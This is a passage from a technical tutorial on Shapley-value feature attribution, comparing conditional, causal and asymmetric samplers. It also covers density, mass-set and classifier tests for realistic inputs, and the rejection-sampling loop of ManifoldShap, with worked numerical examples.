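| Nearest neighbours | 0.307 |
| Neighbours, with copula for large coalitions | 0.236 |
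| Neighbours, with Gaussian for large coalitions | 0.199 |

The first row measures the gap between two value functions, so it is not a reason to reject marginal attributions if those are the goal. If the goal is conditional attributions, even weak dependence between features matters. In a test with three normally distributed features and a linear model, marginal draws were less accurate than every alternative once the correlations exceeded 0.05.

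The choice of distribution can also reverse a practical conclusion. Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts, and they sorted these features into twelve groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under the combined neighbour and Gaussian method lowered it most under marginal draws.

Olsen and colleagues compared many more methods. In simulations with eight normally distributed features, the samplers that assumed normality were usually the most accurate. With a skewed distribution, the Gaussian method became less accurate, and a sampler that assumed the correct distribution did best, followed by an autoencoder.

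No method scored best on every real data set. The next table gives held-out scores for four data sets. Lower is better, and scores are comparable only within a column. All rows except the last come from Olsen and colleagues.

| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 | Red wine, 11 | Income, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
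| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Random forest for each coalition | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Boosted trees for each coalition | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Neural surrogate | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| TabPFN for each coalition | 1.136 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

For the abalone data, where the measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, the choice between marginal and conditional draws matters far more than the choice of conditional method. The difference between the top and bottom rows implies that the marginal method's typical error in v(S) is at least 2.7, in the units of the prediction. For the wine and income data, the models being explained are made of decision trees, and tree-based regressions did best. Olsen and colleagues recommend a regression of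 the same form as the model being explained.

The income column supports Taufiq and colleagues' doubts about surrogates. The neural surrogate scored worse than marginal draws, and Frye and colleagues' version, as implemented by Olsen and colleagues, scored even worse, at 0.085.

Computing time also differs greatly. To explain 250 predictions in one eight-feature simulation, each standard sampler made 15.9 million model calls. The Gaussian method took about nine seconds per prediction. Smooth regressions, one for each coalition, took under two minutes to train and then explained all 250 predictions in half a second. But the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, and for the 14-feature income data, fitting boosted trees for every coalition took 35 days of processor time.

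TabPFN, the last row of the table, greatly reduces this computation. This neural network was pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets, and it makes predictions for a new data set by taking the training rows as part of its input. We can therefore apply it to each coalition without further training. According to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, a single-pass version took about 11 hours on the income data and also scored 0.029. It ran on a graphics card, so the times are not directly comparable.

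TabPFN performed worse when it received all the features as context and had to treat whole columns as missing in the rows it predicted. On the abalone data, the score of the version in the table worsened from 1.136 to 5.074. The paper suggests that this is because TabPFN's training data contained few examples with entire columns missing.

### Sampling from a causal model

To sample from the interventional distribution, we use the equations of a causal model, often called a structural causal model. For a coalition S, we proceed as follows:

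1. Give each feature in S its value in x and ignore its equation, which cuts the arrows from its causes.
2. Go through the missing features in causal order, so that causes come before effects.
3. For each one, draw its noise and compute its value from its equation, using the values already set or drawn for its causes.
4. Run the model on the completed input.

In this example, feature 1 causes feature 2, which causes feature 3. The equations are X₁ = U₁, X₂ = X₁ + U₂ and X₃ = X₂ + U₃, where the U's are independent standard normal noise. The model f(x) = x₁ + x₃ has an average output of 0, and its prediction for the explained input (1, 3, 2) is 3.

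For the coalition {2}, we set X₂ = 3 and ignore its equation. We then draw X₁ from its own equation, say −0.5, and noise for feature 3, say 0.2, which gives X₃ = 3.2. The model's output for the completed input (−0.5, 3, 3.2) is 2.7. Over many draws, X₁ averages 0 and X₃ averages 3, so v({2}) = 3.

If we had only observed that feature 2 was 3, we would also expect its cause, feature 1, to be above average. Its conditional mean is 1.5, so the conditional v({2}) is 4.5. These are the values for all the partial coalitions:

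| Coalition | Marginal | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| {2} | 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| {3} | 2 | 2.67 | 2 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| {1, 3} | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Attributions | (1, 0, 2) | (0.47, 1.97, 0.56) | (4/3, 4/3, 1/3) |

The model doesn't use feature 2, but its interventional attribution is 4/3 because it influences feature 3.

The conditional and interventional values agree for {1} and {1, 2}, as they always do when a coalition contains every cause of its members and there are no hidden common causes. For such coalitions, we can check a causal sampler against held-out rows just as we would a conditional sampler. This check would be wrong for {2}, because intervening is supposed to break the link between feature 2 and its cause.

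### When only part of the causal order is known

With a partial causal order, such as the one Heskes and colleagues used for the bicycle data, we draw the missing features one group at a time. Each draw depends on the values of all earlier groups, whether we fixed or drew them.

Within a group, how we draw the missing features depends on why the features are correlated. If the correlation comes from a hidden common cause, fixing one feature doesn't affect the others, so we ignore the fixed members of the group. If the features influence one another, we also condition on those fixed members. If the running example's two features form one group, v({2}) is 0 with a hidden common cause and 1.35 with mutual influence.

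We still need a conditional sampler for each group, such as the Gaussian formula or an autoencoder, so this method inherits that sampler's errors. It also assumes that no hidden causes link different groups.

### When data can reveal the effect of an intervention

An interventional average is identifiable if the causal graph and the distribution of the observed data determine it. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, give the example of age, education, seniority and salary. Age affects education and also affects salary in other ways, so comparing graduates with everyone else would mix the effects of age and education. We should compare people of the same age and then average over the ages in the whole population:

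$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(E = e)] = \mathbb{E}_A\bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid E = e, A]\bigr]$$

Here Y is salary, E is education and A is age. In a hypothetical firm, half the staff are young and half are old. Young graduates earn 40,000 and old graduates earn 60,000. Because 80% of the graduates are young, graduates earn 44,000 on average. But if everyone had a degree and earned what current graduates their age earn, the average would be 50,000.

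Some effects have no such formula. Suppose family connections, which nobody recorded, influence both education and seniority. We then can't separate education's effect on seniority from the effect of connections, however many rows of data we have.

According to Parafita and colleagues, the do-SHAP method that Jung and colleagues published in 2022 finds a formula of this kind for each coalition and trains machine-learning models to estimate its terms. The method requires a full causal graph, which may include hidden common causes as long as every coalition's effect remains identifiable. But each of the 2^d coalitions may have a different formula, and turning each one into a working estimator is slow manual work.

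### One causal model for every coalition

Parafita and colleagues avoid these separate formulas by training one structural causal model, with the known graph, to reproduce the data distribution. They can then use the model to simulate any intervention. Its equations can be neural networks. Other researchers have used diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, for high-dimensional features such as images.

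The learned equations may differ from the real ones. But if an effect is identifiable and every combination of values has positive probability, every causal model that matches the graph and the observed distribution gives the same value for that effect. If the effect is not identifiable, the trained model will still return a number, but another model that fits the data equally well may return a different one. The program therefore has to test each coalition for identifiability.

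Parafita and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a known causal model, repeating the experiment 30 times. Causal models that gave held-out data a higher likelihood also produced more accurate attributions. A linear model did poorly on both measures, while models built from normalizing flows, a flexible type of neural network, did best. Held-out likelihood is therefore a useful check on the equations, but it can't confirm the direction of the arrows, as the running example showed.

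The team also reduced the number of coalitions to evaluate. Random orderings often produce the same coalition more than once, so a program can store v(S) and reuse it. Different coalitions can also have the same value. In the chain, feature 2 affects the model's output only through feature 3. Once we fix feature 3, also fixing feature 2 changes nothing, so v({2, 3}) = v({3}) and v({1, 2, 3}) = v({1, 3}). The Frontier-Reducibility Algorithm removes such redundant features from each coalition before looking up its stored value.

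On random graphs with up to 20 features, where each possible arrow was present with probability 0.25, the algorithm was about ten times faster than evaluating every coalition from scratch and twice as fast as ordinary caching. The speedup was much smaller for a graph with 100 features and 1,000 orderings, because two random orderings of so many features rarely produce the same coalition. The calculation took 26 minutes without caching, 25 minutes 20 seconds with ordinary caching and 21 minutes 14 seconds with the algorithm.

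The algorithm can't remove a feature that affects the output directly. If we explain a model using only its input features, and it uses all of them, every feature is a direct cause of the output and the algorithm saves no more computation than ordinary caching. It helps when we also attribute the prediction partly to indirect causes. In either case, a stored value should be an average over many draws, because reusing a single noisy output would repeat its error.

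### Putting causal knowledge into the orderings

Using only orderings in which causes come before their effects gives what are called asymmetric Shapley values. If w(O) is the probability of the ordering O, the attribution is

$$\phi_i = \sum_O w(O)\,\bigl(v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O) \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O))\bigr)$$

Ordinary Shapley values give every ordering the same probability, while asymmetric Shapley values give the forbidden orderings a probability of zero. The attributions still sum to v(N) − v(∅), because the contributions in each ordering do.

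In the three-feature chain, the only permitted ordering is 1, 2, 3, and the attributions are (2, 2, −1). Feature 1 receives 2, half of it for its effect on feature 3. Feature 2 receives 2 because its value is 3, when we would expect 1 given its cause. Feature 3 receives −1 because its value is 2, when we would expect 3. The root cause gets full credit for its indirect effects, while each later feature gets credit only for how far its value departs from what we would expect given its causes. Heskes and colleagues suggest that this may match how people assign credit and blame in a sequence of events.

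If we know the complete causal order and there are no hidden common causes, the conditional and interventional value functions give the same attributions, because every coalition along that order contains all the causes of its members. A conditional sampler is then enough, and it only has to handle d − 1 partial coalitions. Hidden common causes make the attributions differ. If such a cause links two features and neither feature causes the other, both orderings are permitted, and the conditional value function credits each feature with the other's effect.

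A partial causal order may permit many orderings, and it is easy to sample them incorrectly. Suppose feature 1 causes feature 2 and feature 3 is unrelated. The permitted orderings are 1, 2, 3; 1, 3, 2; and 3, 1, 2, and each should have probability 1/3. A program that repeatedly picks at random among the features whose causes are already in the ordering gives them probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Drawing orderings uniformly at random and discarding the forbidden ones is correct but becomes very slow when there are many constraints.

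Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, replace the ban with a penalty, which suits causal links that are plausible but uncertain. Each rule that one feature should come before another has a weight, and V(O) is the total weight of the rules that the ordering O breaks. In the simplest version, the probability of an ordering is

$$w(O) \propto e^{-\beta V(O)}$$

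When β is 0, the attributions are ordinary Shapley values, and as β grows, the method approaches a strict ban on breaking the rules. The rules may contradict one another, for example when 1 should precede 2, 2 should precede 3 and 3 should precede 1. A fuller version gives individual features their own weights.

Suppose we suspect that feature 2 causes feature 1 in the running example, and we give that rule a weight of 1. With β = 1, the ordering 2, 1 has probability 0.73. Under the conditional value function, feature 2's attribution is then 0.99, compared with 0.675 for the ordinary Shapley value and 1.35 if the ordering 1, 2 is banned.

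Lee and colleagues tested their method by dividing credit among language models that work together, and did not apply it to feature attributions. They treat β as the user's choice of priorities and recommend reporting results for a range of values. Doing the same would be useful for causal orderings, because we cannot detect a wrong order from the sum of the attributions or from held-out data. An attribution that changes greatly as β rises from 0 depends heavily on the assumed order.

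## Deciding which inputs count as realistic

Conditional samplers are designed to draw realistic values directly. The alternative is to use a simpler sampler, marginal or interventional, and discard completed inputs that fall outside the realistic region Z. This requires a yes-or-no test that works on any input. Taufiq and colleagues let the user choose Z freely but suggest two general definitions that use p, the probability density of the data.

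### The density set and the mass set

The density set contains every point whose density exceeds a threshold ε:

$$D_\varepsilon = \{x : p(x) > \varepsilon\}$$

The mass set is the density set with the highest threshold that still holds at least a share α of the data:

$$P_\alpha = D_{\varepsilon(\alpha)}, \qquad \varepsilon(\alpha) = \sup\{\varepsilon \ge 0 : \Pr(X \in D_\varepsilon) \ge \alpha\}$$

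In the running example, the density peaks at 0.365, so the threshold is ε(α) = 0.365(1 − α). For α = 0.99, the threshold is 0.00365 and the mass set is a narrow ellipse along the diagonal. The explained input (2, 1.5) is inside the ellipse, with density 0.039, while the spliced input (2, −1) is far outside it, with density 5 × 10⁻¹¹. When feature 1 is 2, the set includes only values of feature 2 between 0.8 and 2.8.

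No smaller region holds as much of the data as the mass set. Suppose we replace a piece A of the mass set with a piece B from outside it. The density is above ε everywhere in A and at most ε everywhere in B, so A holds more data per unit of volume than B. B must therefore be larger than A to hold as much data.

A region can hold 99% of the data and still reject almost nothing, so its size matters. Suppose that in the running example we require each feature to lie between −2.58 and 2.58, the range that covers 99% of its values. The resulting square holds slightly less than 99% of the data, but its area is 26.5, compared with 12.6 for the mass set, and it includes (2, −1).

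Which set is smallest depends on how we measure the features, though. Replacing income with its logarithm stretches some parts of the space more than others, so the mass set for log income can include different people from the mass set for income. Changing the units from pounds to pence doesn't change who is included, because it divides every density by the same number.

### Why we choose α and not ε

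That change of units would still make any fixed ε wrong by a factor of 100. The number of features matters even more. The highest density of independent standard normal features is 0.16 with two features and about 10⁻²⁰ with fifty. Practitioners therefore choose α, a share of the data, and derive ε from it, because a share has the same meaning in every data set. *Granulometric Smoothing on Manifolds* (2024) likewise notes that, for density sets in general, the value of the threshold is often irrelevant in practice.

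We don't know the true density, so we estimate it from training rows, evaluate the estimate at each row of a held-out sample, and set ε to the (1 − α) quantile of these values. According to *A comparative simulation study of data-driven methods for estimating density level sets* (2014), Hyndman proposed a quantile rule of this kind in 1996 that uses the same data for both steps. Using separate rows is safer because a kernel estimate is too high at its own training rows, since each row adds to the density at its own location. A threshold taken from those rows would reject too many new ones.

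*Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (Ohn, 2026) describes a calibration rule for prediction sets that also works here. With n held-out rows, let k be (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded down. We set ε to the k-th lowest estimated density among those rows and accept any input whose density is at least ε. A new real row then passes with probability at least α, and at most α + 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties. With 999 held-out rows and α = 0.99, the threshold is the tenth lowest density. For α = 0.999, which Taufiq and colleagues use in most of their experiments, we need at least 999 rows. If there are fewer, k is zero and the test accepts every input.

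This guarantee holds for any density estimate, as long as the new row comes from the same source as the held-out rows. But it applies only to real rows, so a poor estimate can accept the right share of them and still accept many unrealistic splices.

### Kernel density estimation

A kernel density estimate places a small bump, usually a normal curve, on each training row and averages the bumps. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it converges to any reasonably smooth density as the number of rows grows. Its mean squared error is of order n^(−4/(4+d)) for n rows and d features, which is n^(−2/3) for two features and n^(−2/27) for fifty.

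| | 2 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in error from 1,000 to 1,000,000 rows | 100-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Increase in rows needed to halve the error | 2.8-fold | 11,600-fold |

These rates describe how quickly the error shrinks as data is added, but they don't give its size. The test also only has to place each input on the correct side of ε, so an error may not change the result where the density is very high or very low. Even so, with fifty features, more data will hardly improve a bad density estimate.

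The width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, also affects which inputs the test accepts. Suppose we use a bandwidth of 0.5 in the running example, with unlimited data and a threshold that accepts 99% of real rows. When feature 1 is 2, the test accepts values of feature 2 from about 0.1 to 2.8, although the true mass set begins at 0.8. The wide bumps spread the estimated density beyond the narrow ellipse. Ohn cites earlier work showing that the best bandwidth for estimating a density is not the best one for estimating a mass set.

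Kernel estimates are also slow, since each test adds up contributions from every training row, and rejection sampling requires many tests. Taufiq and colleagues point to a faster algorithm, Gan and Bailis's tKDC, which only decides whether the density is above or below ε and may be wrong when the density is very close to ε.

### Variational autoencoders

With many features, Taufiq and colleagues suggest a variational autoencoder, the kind of network that Frye and colleagues used to draw missing features. Computing its density p_θ(x) exactly would mean integrating over every possible code, so training maximises a lower bound instead, known as the ELBO:

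$$\log p_\theta(x) \ge \mathrm{ELBO}(x)$$

If exp(ELBO(x)) is at least ε, then p_θ(x), the autoencoder's density, is too. The test therefore never accepts an input whose p_θ(x) is below ε, although it may reject some whose p_θ(x) is high enough. If p_θ is accurate, the accepted set is conservative.

The argument fails if we set the threshold using quantiles of the bound, which is the convenient choice. The threshold then falls along with the bound, and the test accepts a share α of real rows however loose the bound is. If the bound is tighter for some kinds of input than for others, the test can accept inputs whose density is too low.

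The accuracy of the density estimate is also doubtful. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) tested outlier detectors on two databases of intensive-care patients. Each detector's score was the probability that it rated an unusual row as more unusual than an ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. An autoencoder scored 96% and almost 100% on the two databases when the unusual rows came from the other database, but 80% and 76% when they were ordinary patients with one feature multiplied by ten. The best density method on that second test, which compares the density around a row with the density around its neighbours, scored 84% and 78%. Splices may be even harder to detect, because each of their values is ordinary by itself.

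### A classifier for real and spliced rows

We can train a classifier to tell real rows from spliced ones instead of estimating a density. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, invented this test for an attack. They built models that discriminated by race or sex on real rows but not on the perturbed rows that explanation methods use. For each real row, they replaced a random subset of its features with background values and labelled the result as perturbed unless it was identical to a real row. They then trained a random forest of 100 trees on the real and perturbed rows. Taufiq and colleagues use the same approach to define Z for their real data sets.

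If there are equal numbers of real and spliced rows, the ideal classifier's score is

$$r(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

where q is the density of the spliced rows. The score therefore measures how typical an input is of real data compared with splices, which is different from how common it is. These are the ideal scores in the running example if the splices combine independent draws of the two features:

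| Input | Score | Inside the 99% mass set? |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5) | 0.85 | Yes |
| (2, −1) | 0.00 | No |
| (0, 1) | 0.21 | Yes |
| (4, 3.8) | 1.00 | No |

A density threshold rejects inputs like (4, 3.8) because they are very rare, but a classifier accepts them because their two values fit together and independent draws would hardly ever produce them. The input (0, 1) is reasonably common in real data, so a density threshold would accept it. But it is more common among splices, so a classifier with the usual cutoff of 0.5 would reject it. We should choose the cutoff from the scores of held-out real rows, as we do for ε.

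Slack and colleagues' results show how many real rows the usual cutoff can reject. Their disguised models were meant to agree with the original discriminatory models on real rows. With SHAP-style splices, the disguised models disagreed with the originals on 9% of held-out real rows for criminal defendants, 20% for loan applicants and 25% for US communities. Each disagreement means that the forest misclassified a real row as a splice, so it rejected at least these shares of real rows. The true shares are probably higher, because the two models can agree by chance on a row that the forest rejected.

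When perturbations added random noise to every feature, as the explanation method LIME does, agreement was 100%. But disguises built against that noise did not work against SHAP. A classifier learns to detect the perturbations in its training data, so we should train it on splices from the same sampler that the attribution procedure uses.

### Recent work on tabular outliers

A method's rank on a standard benchmark may be a poor guide to how well it detects splices. ADBench is the most widely used benchmark for outliers in tables. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) conclude in *MacrOData* that its outliers mostly resemble random noise added to every feature, which explains why measuring the distance to the nearest data rows does so well on it. A splice of two real rows is a different kind of outlier. Ding and colleagues' replacement has 2,446 data sets, compared with ADBench's 57, and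 more varied outliers, but for our purpose it is better to test a detector directly on splices.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, studied eight detectors that should reject rows of an unknown class but accept familiar classes from new sources. All eight lost between 5 and 16 percentage points on the measure that Azizmalayeri and colleagues used when the ordinary test rows came from new sources instead of familiar ones. A random split hides this drop because many tables contain several rows for each person, shop or hospital, and the split puts rows from the same source on both sides. If the model will serve new patients or hospitals, we should hold out whole patients or hospitals when we set the threshold. Otherwise the test will reject more real inputs than α suggests.

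A kernel density estimate is the simplest choice for a few continuous features. With many features or mixed types, a classifier trained on the spliced inputs that the sampler produces seems the better starting point, because it learns to recognize the inputs we need to reject.

### Mixed discrete and continuous features

A table with both categories and measurements has no density in the ordinary sense. We can instead multiply the probability of each combination of categories by the density of the measurements given that combination. But ten yes-or-no features already have 1,024 combinations, and most will have too few rows for a separate estimate. Coding the categories as 0 and 1 and applying a kernel density estimate avoids this problem, but it treats values between 0 and 1 as possible.

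Columns with many identical values cause a less obvious error. If most people have capital gains of exactly zero, the estimated density at zero grows without limit as the bandwidth shrinks, and people with gains look unrealistic by comparison. Splitting the column into a yes-or-no feature for having any gains and a separate feature for the amount works better.

Tree-based classifiers can handle a mix of numeric and categorical features without a density estimate. Some autoencoders also handle mixed data, but the one Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested scored about 50%, no better than guessing, at detecting rows with one feature multiplied by ten. If we know a rule, such as that years in work cannot exceed age, we can add it to the test directly. Such a rule needs no data and applies equally to common and rare cases.

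### Rare but real subgroups

A density threshold discards the least dense rows first, and these may all belong to one group. Suppose 99% of patients have two independent, standard normal measurements. The other 1% have a rare disease that gives both measurements a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. With α = 0.99 and the exact density, the mass set includes 99% of patients overall, as intended, but it excludes 90% of those with the disease and only 0.1% of the rest.

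Better density estimation can't fix this, because the density in the example is already exact. Ohn notes the same problem in prediction sets, where a single density level gives uneven coverage even when the density is correct. We can fix it by setting a separate threshold for each group, using the density within that group and held-out rows from it. Each group then has an acceptance rate of about α, although the combined region is no longer the smallest possible. For α = 0.99, this requires at least 99 held-out rows per group, and we must be able to identify the group from the input.

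### When the explained input is outside Z

Taufiq and colleagues define their value function only for explained inputs inside Z. If Z contains 99% of the probability mass, it excludes one real input in a hundred. For such an input x, the full coalition N fixes every feature, so the only candidate is x itself, which the test rejects. The value v(N) is then undefined, and a program that keeps drawing until it finds an acceptable input will never stop. We should therefore check that x is in Z before sampling.

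The explained input in the running example counts as realistic at any usual α. About 11% of the data have a lower density than this input, so it lies inside every mass set with α above 0.9.

If x fails, the simplest response is to give no restricted attribution and report the failure, because the model's prediction for x may also be unreliable. We can instead raise α until x passes, but we should then report the new α and avoid comparing the attributions with those of inputs explained under a smaller Z. Making an exception for x alone defines v(N), but it does not help much because coalitions that leave out only one or two features may still have almost no acceptable completions.

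### Checking the test

We first count how many real rows the test rejects, using rows held out from both fitting the test and setting its threshold. With 1,000 such rows and α = 0.99, we expect about 10 rejections, and anything from 4 to 16 is consistent with chance. We then repeat the count for each subgroup. Five rejections among 50 people would be a clear warning, as we expect only 0.5. To see why a classifier rejects a group, we can compute Shapley values for the classifier's score, as *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) does to find the features that make synthetic rows look unrealistic.

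A test that accepted every input would pass these checks, so we also need to measure how many spliced rows a test rejects. We should deliberately include some impossible splices, such as a 19-year-old with 35 years in work, and the test should reject all of them. Many ordinary splices are realistic by chance, so the test shouldn't reject all of those. If we draw the two features of the running example independently, the exact 99% mass set rejects only 35% of the resulting splices. The kernel estimate with a bandwidth of 0.5 also accepts 99% of real rows, but it rejects only 16% of these splices. When two tests accept the same share of real rows in every subgroup, we should prefer the one that rejects more splices.

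## Adding rejection sampling to the permutation loop

Once we have a way to draw the missing features and a test for realistic inputs, combining them takes only a small change to the permutation procedure. If a completed input fails the test, we draw again. Taufiq and colleagues call the resulting attributions ManifoldShap. They are the Shapley values of the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in Z\bigr]$$

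The two conditions apply in order. We first set the coalition's values, which gives the missing features their interventional distribution. We then keep only the completed inputs that lie in Z. Let p(y | do(X_S = x_S)) be the density of a completed input y before the test, and let a(S) be the acceptance rate, the probability that y lies in Z. The density after the test is

$$p_Z(y) = \frac{p(y \mid do(X_S = x_S))}{a(S)} \quad \text{if } y \in Z, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

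The test divides the density of every input in Z by the same number, so accepted inputs keep their relative frequencies. It removes unrealistic inputs but doesn't make typical inputs more common relative to borderline ones.

The definition requires the acceptance rate a(S) to be positive for every coalition S, and x must lie in Z. Z must also be an open set, meaning that inputs close enough to any member of Z are in Z too, so inputs very close to x pass the test. If the sampler can produce missing values near those of x, the acceptance rate is positive, although it may be too low to be practical.

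If Z contains every possible input, ManifoldShap gives ordinary interventional attributions. If we treat the intervention as acting on the model's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues do, we can draw the missing features from the rows of a data set.

### Why redrawing samples the right distribution

We need to show that the first accepted candidate has density p_Z. Let Y₁, Y₂, … be independent draws from the interventional distribution, each completed with the coalition's values, and let K be the number of the first one that lies in Z. For any set of inputs B, the event that K = k and Y_K is in B requires k − 1 failures, followed by a candidate that is in both B and Z. So

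$$\Pr(K = k,\ Y_K \in B) = (1 - a)^{k-1}\,\Pr(Y_1 \in B \cap Z)$$

where a is short for a(S). The powers of 1 − a sum to 1/a over all k, which gives

$$\Pr(Y_K \in B) = \frac{\Pr(Y_1 \in B \cap Z)}{a} = \Pr(Y_1 \in B \mid Y_1 \in Z)$$

This is the probability that p_Z assigns to B, so the proof is complete.

The first formula also splits into a factor that depends only on k and one that depends only on B, so the number of tries is independent of the accepted input. A candidate accepted on the fiftieth try has the same distribution as one accepted on the first, so we don't need to correct for how long the loop took.

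Devroye (2006), in *Nonuniform Random Variate Generation*, credits rejection sampling to John von Neumann, who proposed it in 1951. The general method samples from a density h using candidates from another density g, where h is never more than c times g. It accepts a candidate y with probability h(y)/(c g(y)) and needs c candidates on average per accepted sample. In our case h is g divided by a inside Z and zero outside, so c = 1/a. The acceptance probability is 1 inside Z and 0 outside, so the decision needs no random number.

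The proof assumes that each new candidate is independent of the rejected ones, so we have to redraw all the missing features together. Suppose two missing features are fair coin flips and Z excludes only the case where both are 1. Redrawing both features after each rejection gives the other three cases a probability of 1/3 each. If we instead redraw only the second feature, the first still equals 1 with probability 1/2, so the case (1, 0) has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each.

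### The algorithm line by line

Taufiq and colleagues add the test to the 2010 algorithm of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. The input x must already have passed the test. To estimate the attribution of feature i, we proceed as follows:

1. Choose the number of samples, m, and set a running total to zero.
2. Draw an ordering uniformly at random, and let S be the set of features before i.
3. Draw values for the features after i from their distribution under do(X_{S∪{i}} = x_{S∪{i}}), and join them to x's values for feature i and the features in S.
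4. If this input is outside Z, repeat step 3.
5. Draw values for feature i and the features after it from their distribution under do(X_S = x_S), and join them to x's values for the features in S.
6. If this input is outside Z, repeat step 5.
7. Run the model on the two accepted inputs, and add the first output minus the second to the running total.
8. Return to step 2 until there have been m samples, then divide the total by m.

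This algorithm draws samples for each input separately, in its own loop, whereas the 2010 algorithm completes both inputs with the same random row. The loops are separate because the two inputs may need different interventional distributions, and one may be in Z when the other is not.

If feature i comes last in the ordering, step 3 draws nothing, and the completed input is x, which passes the test. If feature i comes first, S is empty and step 5 draws a complete input from the data distribution. Almost all such inputs pass, because Z is supposed to contain nearly all real data.

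If an input fails in step 4, we return to step 3, not step 2, so the ordering stays the same until both inputs pass. This is essential for an unbiased estimate. For a given ordering, the proof shows that the first output has expectation v(S ∪ {i}) and the second has expectation v(S). Their difference therefore has expectation v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), whether or not the two draws are independent. Because the orderings are uniformly random, the expected difference over all orderings is the Shapley value φᵢ. The average of m samples has the same expectation and converges to φᵢ as m grows.

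The estimate is unbiased only for the attributions defined by the sampler and test we use. If the sampler's distribution is wrong, or the test accepts unrealistic inputs, the estimate converges to the wrong attributions as we take more samples.

To get attributions for every feature, we can walk through a whole ordering, as with the conditional samplers, and use one accepted input for each coalition. This roughly halves the number of accepted inputs we need without changing the variance of each feature's estimate.

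Taufiq and colleagues published their code, but the repository is archived and consists mainly of scripts for the paper's experiments. Anyone applying the method to other data will probably have to write this loop or adapt the published code.

### Finishing the running example

In the running example, two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, the model is f(x) = x₁ and the explained input is (2, 1.5). Let Z be the 99% mass set, and draw the missing features from their marginal distribution. An input lies in Z if

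$$\frac{x_1^2 - 1.8\,x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{0.19} \le 9.21$$

where 9.21 is −2 ln 0.01. If we fix feature 2 at 1.5, we can rearrange this as (x₁ − 1.35)² ≤ 1.32, so feature 1 must lie between 0.20 and 2.50. A standard normal draw falls in this range with probability

$$a(\{2\}) = \Phi(2.50) - \Phi(0.20) = 0.415$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The accepted values follow a standard normal distribution cut off at 0.20 and 2.50. If φ is the standard normal density, their mean is

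$$v(\{2\}) = \frac{\varphi(0.20) - \varphi(2.50)}{0.415} = 0.901$$

This is the value that was still missing from the example. These are all four coalitions:

| Coalition | Accepted values | Acceptance rate | Expected candidates | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | Any pair in the ellipse | 0.990 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | Feature 2 from 0.81 to 2.79 | 0.208 | 4.81 | 2 |
| Feature 2 | Feature 1 from 0.20 to 2.50 | 0.415 | 2.41 | 0.901 |
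| Both | Nothing to draw | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Feature 2 contributes 0.901 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its attribution is 0.45 and feature 1's is 1.55. Feature 2 is a null feature, but it gets credit because fixing it changes which values of feature 1 pass the test.

The restricted value of 0.901 lies between the marginal value of 0 and the conditional value of 1.35. Both the restricted and the conditional distribution rule out draws such as −1 for feature 1. Within the accepted range, the conditional distribution peaks at 1.35, while the restricted distribution is densest at the lower edge because standard normal draws are more common near zero. Under the restricted distribution, a value of 0.20 is about 2.4 times as likely as 1.35.

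If the candidates were drawn from a causal model in which feature 2 causes feature 1, those for feature 1 would already follow the conditional distribution. The test would accept 99% of them, v({2}) would be 1.35, and the attributions would be (1.325, 0.675). Acceptance rates therefore depend on the sampler as well as on Z, and are highest when the candidates reflect the dependence between the features.

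### What the rejections cost

If the acceptance rate is a, the number of candidates needed for one accepted input has a geometric distribution with mean 1/a and standard deviation √(1 − a)/a. At an acceptance rate of 0.208, the mean is 4.8 candidates and the standard deviation is 4.3. The chance of needing more than 20 is (1 − 0.208)²⁰, or just under 1%.

A rejected candidate requires one draw and one test, but no model call, because step 7 runs the model only on accepted inputs. In the running example, each sample for one feature takes about 4.1 candidates on average and at most two model calls. If the model is slow and the test is fast, the rejections may add little to the running time. They may add a lot if the test is a kernel density estimate over a large data set and the model is a small decision tree.

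Acceptance rates can fall very quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose we have ten independent copies of the running example's pair, and an input is realistic only if every pair lies in its own ellipse. Consider the coalition that fixes the first feature of every pair at 2. A candidate passes only if all ten missing features fall in their accepted ranges, which has probability

$$0.208^{10} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-7}$$

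This is about 1.5 in ten million, so a single accepted input takes 6.7 million candidates on average.

That coalition is among the hardest, but ordinary ones also need many candidates. Suppose each pair of the explained input has the values (2, 1.5), and each of the 20 features is in the coalition with probability 1/2. One pair then needs an expected 2.31 candidates, averaged over its four possible states, if we count the state with nothing to draw as one candidate. Ten pairs need 2.31¹⁰, or about 4,300. We have to average 1/a, not a, because a few coalitions with very low acceptance rates can take up most of the running time.

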